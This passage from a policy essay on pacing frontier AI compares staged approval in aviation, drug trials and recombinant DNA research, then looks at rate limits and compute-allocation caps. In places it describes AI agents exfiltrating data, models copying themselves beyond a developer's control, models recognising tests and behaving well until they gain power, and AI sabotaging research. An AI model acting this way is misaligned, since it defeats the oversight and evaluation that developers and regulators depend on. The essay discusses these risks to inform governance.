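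Amodei acknowledges this problem in his own strategy. He thinks Anthropic can spread good safety practices more effectively when it leads the field, but he also writes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A company might release models in small, careful steps and still shorten the time everyone has to correct faults, because each release encourages its rivals to move faster. Limited access may reduce this effect a little, although news of what Mythos could do spread as soon as Anthropic announced it.

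### Recoveries from reversible harm

The recoveries so far involved harms that people could mostly contain or undo. OpenAI could replace the sycophantic GPT-4o because the model ran on OpenAI's servers, though this did not reverse any decisions users had made on the model's advice. After the Hugging Face attack, the companies could revoke stolen credentials and rebuild their systems, but they could not undo the exposure of some private test data that agents had copied into a public dataset.

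Like Amodei, an expert panel set up by the UN General Assembly warned in September against taking comfort from this recovery. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues' summary of the panel's brief, the fact that people stopped this incident does not guarantee that they could keep control of more capable systems.

OpenAI missed three warnings but still recovered because its agents could not prevent it from shutting them down. If a model had copied itself to computers outside the company, OpenAI might not have had a fourth chance to stop it.

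## What happened when other technologies were scaled up in stages?

AI companies have mostly chosen their own stages and decided when to move to the next one. In some older fields, a developer has to use evidence from one stage to justify the next, and somebody else can refuse permission. How well this works depends partly on how much people know about the danger beforehand. Aviation regulators knew what danger they were guarding against when they let twin-engine airliners fly further from land. Doctors who run the first human trial of a drug know that something may go wrong, but often not what. The biologists who began moving genes between species in the 1970s did not know whether there was any danger.

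### Twin-engine airliners

If one engine of a twin-engine airliner fails over the ocean, the plane has to reach an airport using the other engine. In 1953, US regulators required these planes to stay within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at single-engine speed. According to *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim*, DeSantis's (2013) history of the rule, the piston engines of the time failed about once every 4,000 hours.

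Jet engines were far more reliable than piston engines, and by the early 1980s manufacturers were building twin-engine jets that could cross an ocean. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, gradually let airlines fly them further from land, one step at a time.

| Year | Permitted flying time from an airport | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 60 minutes | None needed |
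| 1977 | 75 minutes, in the Caribbean | Safety review of the area, planes and airlines |
| 1985 | 120 minutes | About 0.05 engine shutdowns per 1,000 hours, and a year's experience with the plane |
| 1988 | 180 minutes | 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, and a year at 120 minutes |
| 2000 | 207 minutes, in the North Pacific | Existing approval for 180 minutes, and extra equipment |
| 2007 | More than 207 minutes on some routes | Greater reliability and further safety measures |

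The FAA normally wanted 250,000 engine-hours of service before it judged a combination of plane and engine. Over that many hours, an engine type that averaged 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours would shut down about 12 times, and one that averaged 0.02 would shut down about 5 times. This gave the FAA enough failures to compare engines reasonably well and to investigate the cause of each one.

The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003) includes a risk model in which the danger rises with the square of the shutdown rate, because two engines have to fail. In a simplified version, each engine shuts down r times an hour and the flight to an airport takes t hours. The chance of losing both engines, per hour of flight, is then about

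2r²t.

This comes to one in 100 million at the 120-minute standard and about one in 400 million at the 180-minute standard. Planes could fly 50% further from an airport and still be about four times safer by this measure. At constant risk, they could have flown more than 12 hours from an airport, so the FAA allowed only a small part of the extra distance that better engines could have justified.

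The FAA also used its power to refuse. Lynn Helms, its head in the early 1980s, told Boeing it would be "a cold day in hell" before he let twin-engine planes fly long routes over water. He worried mainly about whether one engine could keep the plane flying and also power its electrics, hydraulics and de-icing. Boeing added another generator and fire suppression in the cargo hold, and Helms reportedly softened. When manufacturers asked for a 180-minute limit in 1987, the FAA did not agree at first because no combination of plane and engine had yet flown a million engine-hours.

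Early flights revealed problems, usually while the plane was still close to an airport. Between May 1985 and December 1986, airlines made 13,000 flights under the new rules and reported 25 incidents, only six of them more than an hour from an airport. An FAA official admitted being a little surprised by the number of engine problems in the first six months. Some came from poor maintenance, such as a loose gearbox part that let oil leak, which a test of the engine's design would probably have missed. In 1987, a review commissioned by the FAA found that the rules were flawed because a strong headwind could lengthen a 120-minute diversion by 20% or more, while the fire suppression might last only slightly longer than 120 minutes.

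According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the programme then grew from fewer than 1,000 extended twin-engine flights a month worldwide in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the rate of engine shutdowns fell by more than half. DeSantis concluded in 2013 that no such flight had ever been lost to a danger the rules were meant to address. In 2003, a United Airlines Boeing 777 flew for 177 minutes on one engine and landed safely in Hawaii.

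The cautious limits on twin-engine planes made flights longer and wasted fuel. The first flight under the 1985 rules, from Boston to Paris, took 20 to 30 minutes longer than a direct route. Even so, the plane burned about 7,000 pounds less fuel an hour than the three-engine plane that usually flew there. Twin-engine planes could not serve Hawaii from the US mainland until the FAA allowed them to fly up to 180 minutes from an airport.

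Some of this delay was probably unnecessary, because thirteen other countries allowed extended flights of some kind between 1980 and 1985 without trouble. But the FAA used the wait to get better equipment and maintenance, and the maintenance helped to pay for itself by preventing engine shutdowns. At a seminar in 1991, airlines put the average cost of a shutdown at $850,000, more than a typical plane earned in profit in a year.

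### Skipping a stage, and going back one

Boeing did not want 777 customers to wait two years to use the plane's full range. It asked the FAA to allow 180-minute diversions from the first day, with tests in place of experience. Boeing ran an engine through 3,000 simulated flights, because 97% of propulsion problems appeared within that many flights. It also flew eight three-hour diversions on one engine, which matched the total diversion time of its older 767 in five years of extended flights.

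The FAA agreed in 1995. The tests had added nine months to certification, and FAA staff had spent about three times as many hours on the 777 as on any other plane. European regulators allowed only 120 minutes at launch, and United Airlines kept to that limit for the first few months to reassure its pilots. The 777 later flew safely under the longer limit, so good tests can sometimes replace years of waiting.

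The FAA has also withdrawn a stage it had granted. The formula above assumes that the two engines fail independently, but in 2018 Rolls-Royce found that this was wrong for some engines on the Boeing 787. One engine's failure made the other's more likely, because pilots would then run the remaining engine at high thrust for hours, which could make its compressor blades vibrate until they broke.

AINonline's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018) reports that the FAA cut the limit for these planes from 330 minutes to 140. An updated order in the Federal Register (2018) banned extended flights at some thrust ratings and gave airlines four days to change their flight manuals. The FAA skipped the usual public consultation because of the danger to passengers. It acted on engine failures and cracked blades from the previous year, without waiting for a plane to lose both engines.

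### Six volunteers in an hour

On 13 March 2006, staff at a private research unit in London gave eight healthy men infusions ten minutes apart. Six received TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system and that nobody had tried in people. The other two received salt water.

*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after the infusions, and blood pressure fell after about four hours. Within 12 to 16 hours, all six men who had received the drug were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. All survived, though two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

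In one first-in-man drug trial, staff staggered the doses, but the intervals were much shorter than the time the drug took to cause symptoms. The first infusion was at 8:00 and the sixth at 9:00, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007). The earliest headache could not have begun before 8:50, when staff had already treated nearly everyone.

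The table shows how many of the six men would have received TGN1412 if staff had stopped dosing as soon as they saw a warning sign in the first man.

| Time between doses of the drug | Treated before a headache at 60 minutes | Treated before critical illness at 12 hours | Time from first dose to sixth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6 | 6 | 50 minutes |
| 2 hours | 1 | 6 | 10 hours |
| 24 hours | 1 | 1 | 5 days |

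If staff had waited a day between doses, probably one man would have become critically ill instead of six. The wait would have added only five days to the trial, and nobody would have needed to understand the drug better or predict the reaction. A two-hour gap would have been enough only if staff had been willing to stop the trial because of a headache. Spacing the doses would not have helped the first man, who needed a lower dose or better laboratory tests beforehand.

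The UK medicines regulator and a research ethics committee could have refused the trial, but both approved it. Neither questioned the interval between doses, even though the drug's developer had told the committee that a dangerous immune reaction was possible but unlikely. The volunteers' information sheet gave "practical reasons" for staggering the doses. Blood samples taken eight hours after the infusions went to an outside laboratory, so the doctors did not have the results while the men were getting worse.

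After the trial, the regulator defended its design. Joe Collier, a professor of medicines policy, disagreed in the BMJ's *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design* and argued that treating the men one at a time could have spared some of them. The Royal Statistical Society recommended that before each trial, researchers propose and justify an interval between doses, unless they can show that the risk is low enough to treat people together. It also wanted them to state how long laboratory safety results would take, since a longer interval helps less if the results arrive after the next dose.

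The European Medicines Agency issued a guideline on first trials in humans in 2007 and revised it after a French trial of a pain drug killed one healthy volunteer and seriously injured five others (Van Bael & Bellis, *EMA Revises Guideline on Risk Identification and Mitigation*, 2017). The agency's revised *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) covers precautions within and between dose groups, and rules for stopping. Under the guideline, researchers should also use results from one part of a trial to decide whether to begin the next, rather than raising the dose just because time has passed.

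### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes for cancer or drug resistance might escape from a laboratory. The experiment that heightened these fears also attracted entrepreneurs, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025).

In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists to suspend some of these experiments. Many protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The following February, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists also present. The scientists decided, though not unanimously, that the work should resume under strict guidelines. The National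 Academy of Sciences approved the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) in May.

In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, issued guidelines that matched precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Low-risk work could take place in an ordinary lab, while riskier work needed sealed facilities or weakened bacteria that could not easily survive outside the lab. The NIH banned a few experiments and could withdraw funding from institutions that broke the rules, but it had much less power over private companies.

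The NIH began to relax the guidelines in the late 1970s, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed few special precautions. This was partly because of new evidence. For example, researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found it far less infectious than the virus itself. Scientists had also been doing such experiments for several years without an outbreak.

The original suspension lasted about seven months, which is short for a new field. The guidelines were a heavier burden, because for several years some researchers had to build special laboratories or postpone experiments they could later do on an ordinary lab bench.

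### Was the caution necessary?

Recombinant DNA research has not caused any known epidemic. This could be because the danger was always small or because the precautions worked, and the early record is not enough to tell which.

The number of safe experiments also matters. If n similar experiments produce no accident, people can be about 95% confident that the chance of an accident in each is below 3/n. After 10,000 safe experiments, that limit is 0.03%. This is reassuring if an accident would make one technician ill, but not if it might start a pandemic, because even a one-in-a-million chance of that could be too high.

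Relaxing the rules in steps gave much better evidence. Scientists did far more experiments with far fewer precautions, and the feared epidemics still did not happen. Most of this work was probably never very dangerous and did not need the strictest precautions. The suspension was still reasonable, because nobody had this evidence in 1974 and it was worth waiting seven months to think about the danger. The restrictions on the most dangerous experiments, such as those with genes for powerful toxins, are harder to judge because few people ever did those experiments without strong safeguards.

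A regulator who never loosens a rule may never find out whether it was needed. This is a good reason to prefer an adaptive speed limit to a permanent cap, provided that people could recover from the harm if the regulator loosened the limit too far.

### How AI compares

Rosenbacke and colleagues found that almost all of the fifty older mechanisms they studied for checking powerful people and institutions began as a single rule applied at a single point. Extended twin-engine flights began this way, with a 15-minute exception for two airlines in the Caribbean. Outsiders to most AI laboratories, by contrast, can ask questions, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. Even if governments gave someone that power, AI would be harder to scale up safely in stages than planes or drugs.

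| | Twin-engine flights | First drug trials | Recombinant DNA | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does harm show quickly? | Yes, though measuring failure rates takes years | Often within hours or days | Infections might, but cancers could take years | Sometimes, but people may miss it for months |
| Does it stay local? | To the people on one flight | To the volunteers | Not if an organism spreads | Not if a system attacks or copies itself elsewhere |
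| Can people reverse a stage? | Yes, within days | They can stop the trial, but not undo a dose | They can stop the work, but not recall an escaped organism | Only while the developer controls every copy |
| Can the thing tested respond to the test? | No | No | No | Yes |

Drug trials suggest waiting longer between stages than harm takes to appear. OpenAI took 68 days to catch the Hugging Face problem and was training several research models at once during that time. This resembles dosing the next volunteer before the first has had time to react. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that laboratories publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it, which would at least show outsiders when checking takes longer than building.

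Spacing the doses of TGN1412 would have protected the later volunteers because one man's reaction could not make the next man ill. Similarly, a crash would kill the people on one plane, and regulators could then ground the others. But AI agents can attack computers far from the laboratory, and thousands of copies with the same fault can act at the same time. In this respect the worst AI risks are closer to those that worried biologists in 1974, who feared that a single escape might be enough to cause a disaster. Small stages may not limit the harm in such cases, so developers also need working containment in place before the first test.

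A regulator can take more risk with a stage that it can reverse. The FAA could reduce the limit for the 787 in days because airlines could change their routes or use other planes. An AI company can also go back to an older model quickly, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but only if customers can still manage with it and nobody else has a copy of the new one. A regulator might therefore reasonably let a company try a stronger model on its own servers sooner than it would let the company publish the weights.

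**Response to testing.** Eleven FAA representatives were on board the first extended flight to Paris to watch the engine readings, and their presence did not change how the engines ran. The 777's tests could replace years of service because an engine cannot recognise that it is being tested and run more carefully. AI models often can tell a test from real use. If a model passes 3,000 tests without a serious fault, the 3/n rule puts its failure rate below one in 1,000, but only in conditions like those of the tests. If the model behaved well because it recognised the tests, a regulator can infer almost nothing from that figure about what the model will do elsewhere.

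A regulator could rely more on evidence from ordinary use, as the FAA did before the 777. But an AI model could behave well only until it had more power, a risk that doesn't arise with an engine that has run well for 250,000 hours.

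## What happened when rules limited the rate itself?

The FAA let airlines fly further from land as the evidence on their engines improved. Some other rules have limited pace directly, regardless of the evidence on safety. Britain's Parliament held road vehicles to walking pace from 1865, five naval powers almost stopped building battleships in 1922, and stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast.

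The naval treaty is the closest of these to a speed limit on a technology, because it restricted how many new ships countries could build. The road law limited how fast vehicles moved, so it capped the level of their performance, and a trading halt slows price changes. These cases are analogies, but they show how people behave when a rule fixes the pace.

### Four miles an hour

Most steam engines on British roads in the 1860s pulled ploughs and threshing machines from farm to farm. The Locomotive Act of 1861 allowed them 10 miles an hour in the country and 5 in towns, and let the Home Secretary restrict them wherever they caused danger. The law seems to have helped road steamers spread at first. Nicholson (1982), in *The Losing Battle, 1861–81*, writes that their number grew faster because they now had legal recognition and paid the same tolls as horse-drawn traffic.

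The Act of 1865 cut the limits to 4 and 2 miles an hour, with a £10 fine. It also required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Despite these restrictions, the bill's sponsor in the House of Lords, the Earl of Hardwicke, wanted to help the engines. According to Hansard's *Second reading*, part of the official record of Parliament, he complained that local authorities had asked the Home Secretary to intervene so often that road haulage had almost stopped. His bill abolished the Home Secretary's power to intervene and set lower fixed limits.

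The Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, gave a milder account in the Commons debate (Hansard, *HC Deb 26 April 1865 vol 178 cc1060-71*). He said he had never banned the engines from a district, but in several places he had allowed them out only at night.

The fixed limit was probably the better rule for farmers. Lord Kinnaird, who owned two engines and had farms five miles apart, told the Lords that he would have to give the engines up if he could move them only between midnight and six. At 4 miles an hour the trip took 75 minutes instead of 30, but he could make it by day. The limit was much worse for long journeys. The Earl of Caithness had driven an engine 160 miles from Inverness to John o'Groats, a trip that would take 16 hours at 10 miles an hour and 40 at 4. The law therefore did little harm to existing machines, but it greatly harmed any future vehicle that people would buy for its speed.

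MPs had little evidence about what speed was safe. Grey knew of fatal accidents, while another member said that engines had used the narrow streets of Rochester and Chatham for seven years without one. A third suspected that 10 miles an hour would be better than 2 in London, because a slow engine blocks the traffic for longer. They voted 73 to 35 that the man in front should walk 60 yards ahead instead of 100.

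Parliament dropped the red flag in 1878 but kept the speed limits, and somebody still had to walk ahead. The limits lasted until 1896, when a new Act exempted vehicles under three tons. The Act set a ceiling of 14 miles an hour for these vehicles and let regulators choose a lower speed (vLex's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896*), and they chose 12. In the debate, one MP had argued against any hard and fast rule because horse-drawn coaches used to go faster than 10 miles an hour and were harder to stop (Hansard's *HC Deb 30 July 1896 vol 43 cc1112-6*). Heavy engines were not exempted, and in 1916 Commercial Motor's *The Law of Locomotives Article IL* was still warning their owners about the limits of 4 and 2 miles an hour.

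### Did the law hold back the British car?

Historians disagree about this. The economic historian Foreman-Peck argues in *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car* that the restrictions markedly reduced the incentive to invent in Britain until 1896. Few entrepreneurs will develop a product for a market that the law has nearly closed, so few people have a reason to campaign for opening it. By the time the market is obvious, foreign companies have a lead. When people finally campaigned against the British law, Parliament changed it quickly.

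According to Foreman-Peck's figures, the average speed in French motor races was 11.8 miles an hour in June 1895, nearly three times the British limit for country roads. In September 1896, two months before Britain's new ceiling took effect, the average was 14.3, already above that ceiling. By March 1900 it was 30.8.

Nicholson (1982) describes a similar reversal in *The Birth of a Giant, 1862–93*. Britain had led in road vehicles for a century, but by about 1890 cars were running in France and Germany in greater numbers than ever before, and Britain was following.

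Ville (1990), in *The Motor Vehicle Industry*, doubts that Britain was so backward, because its motor engineering made steady progress. Some historians think the Act hardly mattered. They blame large engineering firms for staying out of the business and a tradition that valued fine workmanship over cheap production.

Germany's experience also makes it harder to blame the law. Germans built the first successful petrol cars in the mid-1880s and had no Red Flag Act, yet Foreman-Peck counts only 94 car makers that entered the German industry between 1895 and 1904, compared with 322 in France and 334 in Britain. The British figure suggests that companies recovered quickly once the law changed, though many of them may have made very few cars.

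The law probably delayed the car in Britain, but by about a decade at most, because no practical petrol car existed before 1885. It may also have discouraged earlier inventions, though there is no way to count them.

### The naval building holiday

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. They agreed to build almost no new capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, for ten years. The treaty also capped the level of each fleet, allowing the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the pause to the end of 1936, though France and Italy kept the right to build a few replacements.

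The negotiators had trouble deciding which ships to allow. Japan refused to scrap the *Mutsu*, a battleship it had just finished. To keep the balance, they let the United States complete two more ships and Britain build two new ones. A pause at the current level favours anyone who finishes a project just before it starts, so countries have a reason to hurry while they negotiate.

The treaty did stop a race, however. The United States had already launched the battleship *Washington*, but it removed the unfinished ship from the navy's list two days after the signing and later sank it as a target. Japan cancelled four planned ships of 47,500 tons with 18-inch guns.

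Navies then moved much of their effort to cruisers. The Washington Treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could have, and all five navies began building cruisers close to the maximum size. In 1930 the London Treaty limited the number of cruisers with 8-inch guns to 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. Japan responded with the *Mogami* class, whose fifteen 6.1-inch guns were small enough for the ships to count as light cruisers. The United States then built its own fifteen-gun light cruisers. After the treaties lapsed, Japan replaced the *Mogami* guns with 8-inch ones.

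Navies also put effort into aircraft carriers and existing battleships. The treaty let the United States and Japan turn some unfinished capital ships into carriers, and several navies gave their old battleships new engines and better protection.

### Did the holiday store up a jump?

The naval holiday could be used to test the worry that restraint leads to a sudden jump later. Heninger set the naval case aside because he didn't trust the tonnage data, but we can count how many ships each country started.

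Neither Britain nor the United States made up for the missing years after the holiday on building battleships ended. Britain began two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the holiday, and three more by the end of July. This was sudden, but it only returned Britain to its rate between 1910 and 1913, when it ordered about five capital ships a year. Britain then began no more until 1939. The United States started ten battleships between October 1937 and January 1941, compared with the sixteen capital ships that Congress had authorised in 1916.

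The ships had improved. The second *Washington*, which the United States began in 1938, was only slightly heavier than the first, at 35,000 tons instead of 32,600, but its top speed was 28 knots instead of 21. Part of that increase came from 16 years of improvements in engines, and part came from a choice to build a faster ship, since Britain already had a 31-knot battlecruiser in 1920. Japan's *Yamato*, begun in November 1937, was about 64,000 tons, roughly a third larger than the ships Japan had cancelled in 1922.

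This looks more like growth resuming at its old rate than a return to the old trend. One reason is that British makers of armour and heavy guns had lost much of their capacity during the holiday because nobody was ordering battleships. Heninger expected this kind of effect where a paused industry is the main customer for its inputs.

Battleships also take years to build. The second *Washington* entered service in May 1941, a quick 35 months after work began. A company with idle chips could start using them the day a pause ended, so the naval record is weak evidence that an AI pause would end as gradually.

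The holiday is hard to blame for the rearmament that followed. It probably explains why so many ships were started at once, but countries wanted them because war was approaching. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Treaty. Germany was rearming under Hitler, and Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935. France and Italy had begun new battleships in 1932 and 1934, before the holiday ended. Many existing ships were also more than 20 years old by 1937, so navies would have needed replacements even in a peaceful decade.

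### Halting a falling market

A circuit breaker stops trading on a stock exchange when prices move too far in a day. It gives traders time to check the news and reconsider. US exchanges adopted circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987.

Under the current US rules, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 index stops trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends the day. The first two halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the session. In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the index reached the 7% limit on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. It never reached the 13% limit, although it closed 12% down on the 16th. On the 18th it recovered to close about 5% down.

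China introduced a stricter scheme on 4 January 2016. A move of 5% in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% ended trading for the day. The index reached both limits on the first day. After the first halt, it took seven minutes of trading to reach the 7% limit, according to Astro Awani's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets*.

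The same thing happened faster three days later. Shanghai Daily's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated market's plunge* (2016) reports that the first halt began at 9:42, twelve minutes after the market opened. Trading ended for the day 29 minutes after the opening, in the shortest session in the history of China's markets, according to CISI's *Circuit breakers*. Excluding the halt, the market traded for about 14 minutes. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening and said it had amplified volatility, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland.

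### Why traders rush towards a limit

Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose a trader may need to sell today. Let p be the chance that the market closes before the trader sells, L the extra loss from being stuck until tomorrow, and c the cost of selling in a hurry. The trader should sell now if

p × L > c.

If L is 5% and c is 0.5%, it makes sense to sell whenever p is above 10%. Each sale pushes prices closer to the limit, which raises p for everyone else, so people who didn't want to sell may sell too.

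The gap between the first halt and the closure therefore matters a lot. New York had a similar problem in October 1997, when its limits were also close together.

| Market | First halt | Closure for the day | Gap | Trading time from reopening to closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 27 October 1997 | About 4.5% | About 7.1% | 2.6 points | 24 minutes |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | 2 points | 7 minutes |
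| China, 7 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | 2 points | About 2 minutes |
| United States, March 2020 | 7% | 20% | 13 points | Never closed early |

US exchanges moved their limits much further apart in 1998. In March 2020, a trader who came back after the first halt had little reason to fear a closure, and the next halt would have lasted only 15 minutes.

Economists who studied the 1997 halts found trading patterns consistent with a magnet effect. Others looked at Chinese prices in 2015, before the scheme began, and found no sign that the market was especially likely to reach the second threshold once it had reached the first. This doesn't refute the effect, because traders in 2015 had no closure to fear. If anything, it makes it less likely that the two rushes of January 2016 were ordinary falls.

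But Chinese investors had other reasons to sell. Some analysts expected large shareholders to sell more than 1 trillion yuan of shares when a ban on their sales expired, which was about to happen, according to Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017). The Shanghai market also kept falling after the regulator dropped the scheme and ended January down about 23%. The limits probably sped up the falls on those two days without causing the wider decline.

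China's first limit was also too low for such a volatile market. Fuller Treacy Money's *China's Seven-Minute Selling Frenzy Shows Circuit-Breaker Risks* reports that prices would have triggered it 20 times in the previous summer.

### What carries over to AI

Three famous cases can show how such rules go wrong, but not how often, partly because a rule that works quietly attracts less attention. They are also less useful for predicting how likely failure is with AI, because none of them involved a technology that helps to improve itself.

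The naval treaties give the best evidence that people move their effort to whatever a rule leaves open. The other two cases are weaker. British travellers already had trains and horses. Hong Kong shares fell 7% in the first week of 2016, but bad news from China could explain the fall even if no investors switched markets. Still, AI companies have at least as much reason as navies had to look for a way around a limit.

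A limit can still be useful when people substitute something else for what it restricts. A 10,000-ton cruiser is less than a third the size of a 35,000-ton battleship, so a navy that built one instead of the other was still building a less powerful ship. A regulator needs to know how dangerous the substitute is. If developers who could not use more compute reached the same capability another way, the limit would achieve very little.

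A measure can also stop tracking the danger. Parliament wrote the 1865 limits for engines of up to 14 tons, then applied them to light cars that could stop quickly. The naval treaties restricted battleships while aircraft were becoming a greater threat to those ships. In December 1941, Japanese aircraft sank the *Prince of Wales*, one of the two battleships that Britain began on New Year's Day 1937. The road limits lasted 31 years and the naval holiday about 15. AI changes much faster than either technology did, so a regulator would have to review its measure every few months.

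How a rule ends also matters. The naval holiday had a fixed end date, so Britain could prepare to start building the morning after it expired. Britain, the United States and France kept a limit on the size of each ship under a new treaty in 1936, but Japan refused to join, and the others raised the limit in 1938. The 1896 road law made a smoother change by replacing a low speed limit with a higher one that regulators could adjust.

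The start of a rule can also cause a rush. If companies know a certain test result will trigger a long pause, one that is close to that result may start its largest training run early or avoid the test. The traders' formula suggests two remedies. A regulator could make the first pause short, so that companies lose little by being caught in it, or count runs that began before the pause, so that they gain nothing by hurrying. The 0.2 OOM proposal similarly sets its starting date in the past.

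## What could be limited, and how would it be measured?

A regulator who wants to slow AI has to choose something to measure. After months of talk about pacing, Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (November 2026) that "no one knows what that means". He warned that policymakers would resort to a flawed rule if nobody worked out a good one. The proposals so far would measure the number of chips, test scores, days of waiting or the chance of disaster. Each leaves companies some way to keep improving their models within the rules, much as navies turned to cruisers when a treaty stopped them from building battleships.

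### Reserving chips for other work

The AI Futures Project suggested four rules in August 2026, a week after the open letter on pacing. It proposed starting with the simplest and moving on to rules that could work better but are harder to administer.

The simplest limit is a temporary pause in which companies use all their compute to run existing models for customers. Auditors would only have to confirm that the chips were doing nothing else, so the government could begin the pause almost immediately. The AI Futures Project sees this as a stopgap until a rule that allows some training is ready.

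The next option sets minimum shares of a company's compute for particular uses. For example, a company might have to use at least 70% to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access inside the company would check how it used its chips.

A company could get around the customer share by counting its own research as a sale. It might let another firm use its models to generate training data and then buy that data. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on records of customers' use. If the penalties were harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be sufficient to enforce these bans.

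The safety share is harder to police, because much research improves both safety and capability. For instance, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. The company would have to publish the code and results from this part of its compute, with limited exceptions, so if it did capability research there, it would pay for all of it and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would therefore not have to decide whether a project counted as safety or capability research.

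A company may keep its best methods out of any experiment that it has to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant. The AI Futures Project would start with a share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if the company spent it all on capability, and raise it to 25% once the disclosure rules worked. Even then, it assumes that the safety research would help capability as much as another 5% of compute would, raising the effective share for capability research from 5% to 10%.

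### What a fixed share does over time

The AI Futures Project criticises its own proposal because fixed shares add most of the extra time while systems are still fairly weak. For example, a rule that halves the speed of research adds six months to an early stage of takeoff that would have taken six months, but only three weeks to a late stage that would have taken three weeks. The AI Futures Project would prefer to add most of the time late, because late systems are more dangerous and also more useful to safety researchers.

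This criticism may be too harsh, because slowing down early works best in Gan's model if early lessons carry over to stronger systems.

A cap set as a fixed share of compute also allows more research as a company buys more chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies use no more than 15% of their compute for capability research. Its example is a company that starts at 64%. If the company's total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, it will have four times as much in a year, and 15% of that will equal 60% of its present total. The cap would therefore set the company's research compute back by about a year but would not stop it from growing.

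Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In Gan's model, cutting the share for capability research from 50% to 15% slows research to 55% of its uncapped speed and adds about seven months to an 18-month climb. Part of the difference may come from the starting date, since Larsen and Dean's cap would probably begin before AI fully automates software engineering, which is where Gan's climb starts. Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

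### A cap and a tax

A limit on the amount of research compute, rather than the share, would not loosen in this way. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a hard cap on a company's total research compute, and a tax below the cap that gets steeper as the company uses more. A separate cap on each training run would make evasion harder. The essay recommends the hard cap for dangers that could arrive suddenly, such as a loss of control, and the tax for gradual harms, such as social disruption.

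Suppose a company pays no tax on its first $10 billion of research compute, 50% on the next $10 billion and 200% on another $10 billion, and may not exceed $30 billion. At the cap, it pays $25 billion in tax. Many companies would stop well short of the cap, but one that expected to win the race might pay. Koh and Sanguanmoo's objection to taxes applies here, but the hard cap would still stop a company willing to pay any price.

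Companies would have a new reason to split up or hire contractors, since each firm might get its own compute allowance. A regulator would have to add together the compute of firms that share results.

### Who checks the chips?

All these rules require reliable accounts of what each company's chips are doing. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that the same is true of rules that don't mention compute, such as a ban on using new models for research. A company could break almost any such rule by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

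The proposal's website, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), describes accounts in which the company would record each job's type of work, hours of chip time and kind of chip, along with details such as the user, model and data. An independent auditor would check the records before the company published the totals. The published accounts would also show how much of its customer work the company later trained on, which would expose one way of hiding research.

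Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not withstand a company determined to cheat during a real slowdown. With extra measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 15% for capability research might really be using 21%. By Gan's square-root rule, its research would then go about 18% faster than the cap was meant to allow. This would weaken the limit but preserve most of its effect.

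### Waiting before using a new model

Another approach, the AI Futures Project's third option, would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The wait would delay when AI systems become able to sabotage research or pass on their own goals to the next model. The public would also probably get each model before its developer used it for research, giving the rest of society more time to respond. Because the rule slows only the work that AI does, it has the greatest effect where AI is speeding up research the most.

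The wait Amodei proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* is much shorter, at 60 to 90 days. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei points out that AI companies have used models for years to write code that filters data and to make their chips' calculations more efficient. He wants the wait to separate such routine uses from recursive self-improvement that no person directs or understands.

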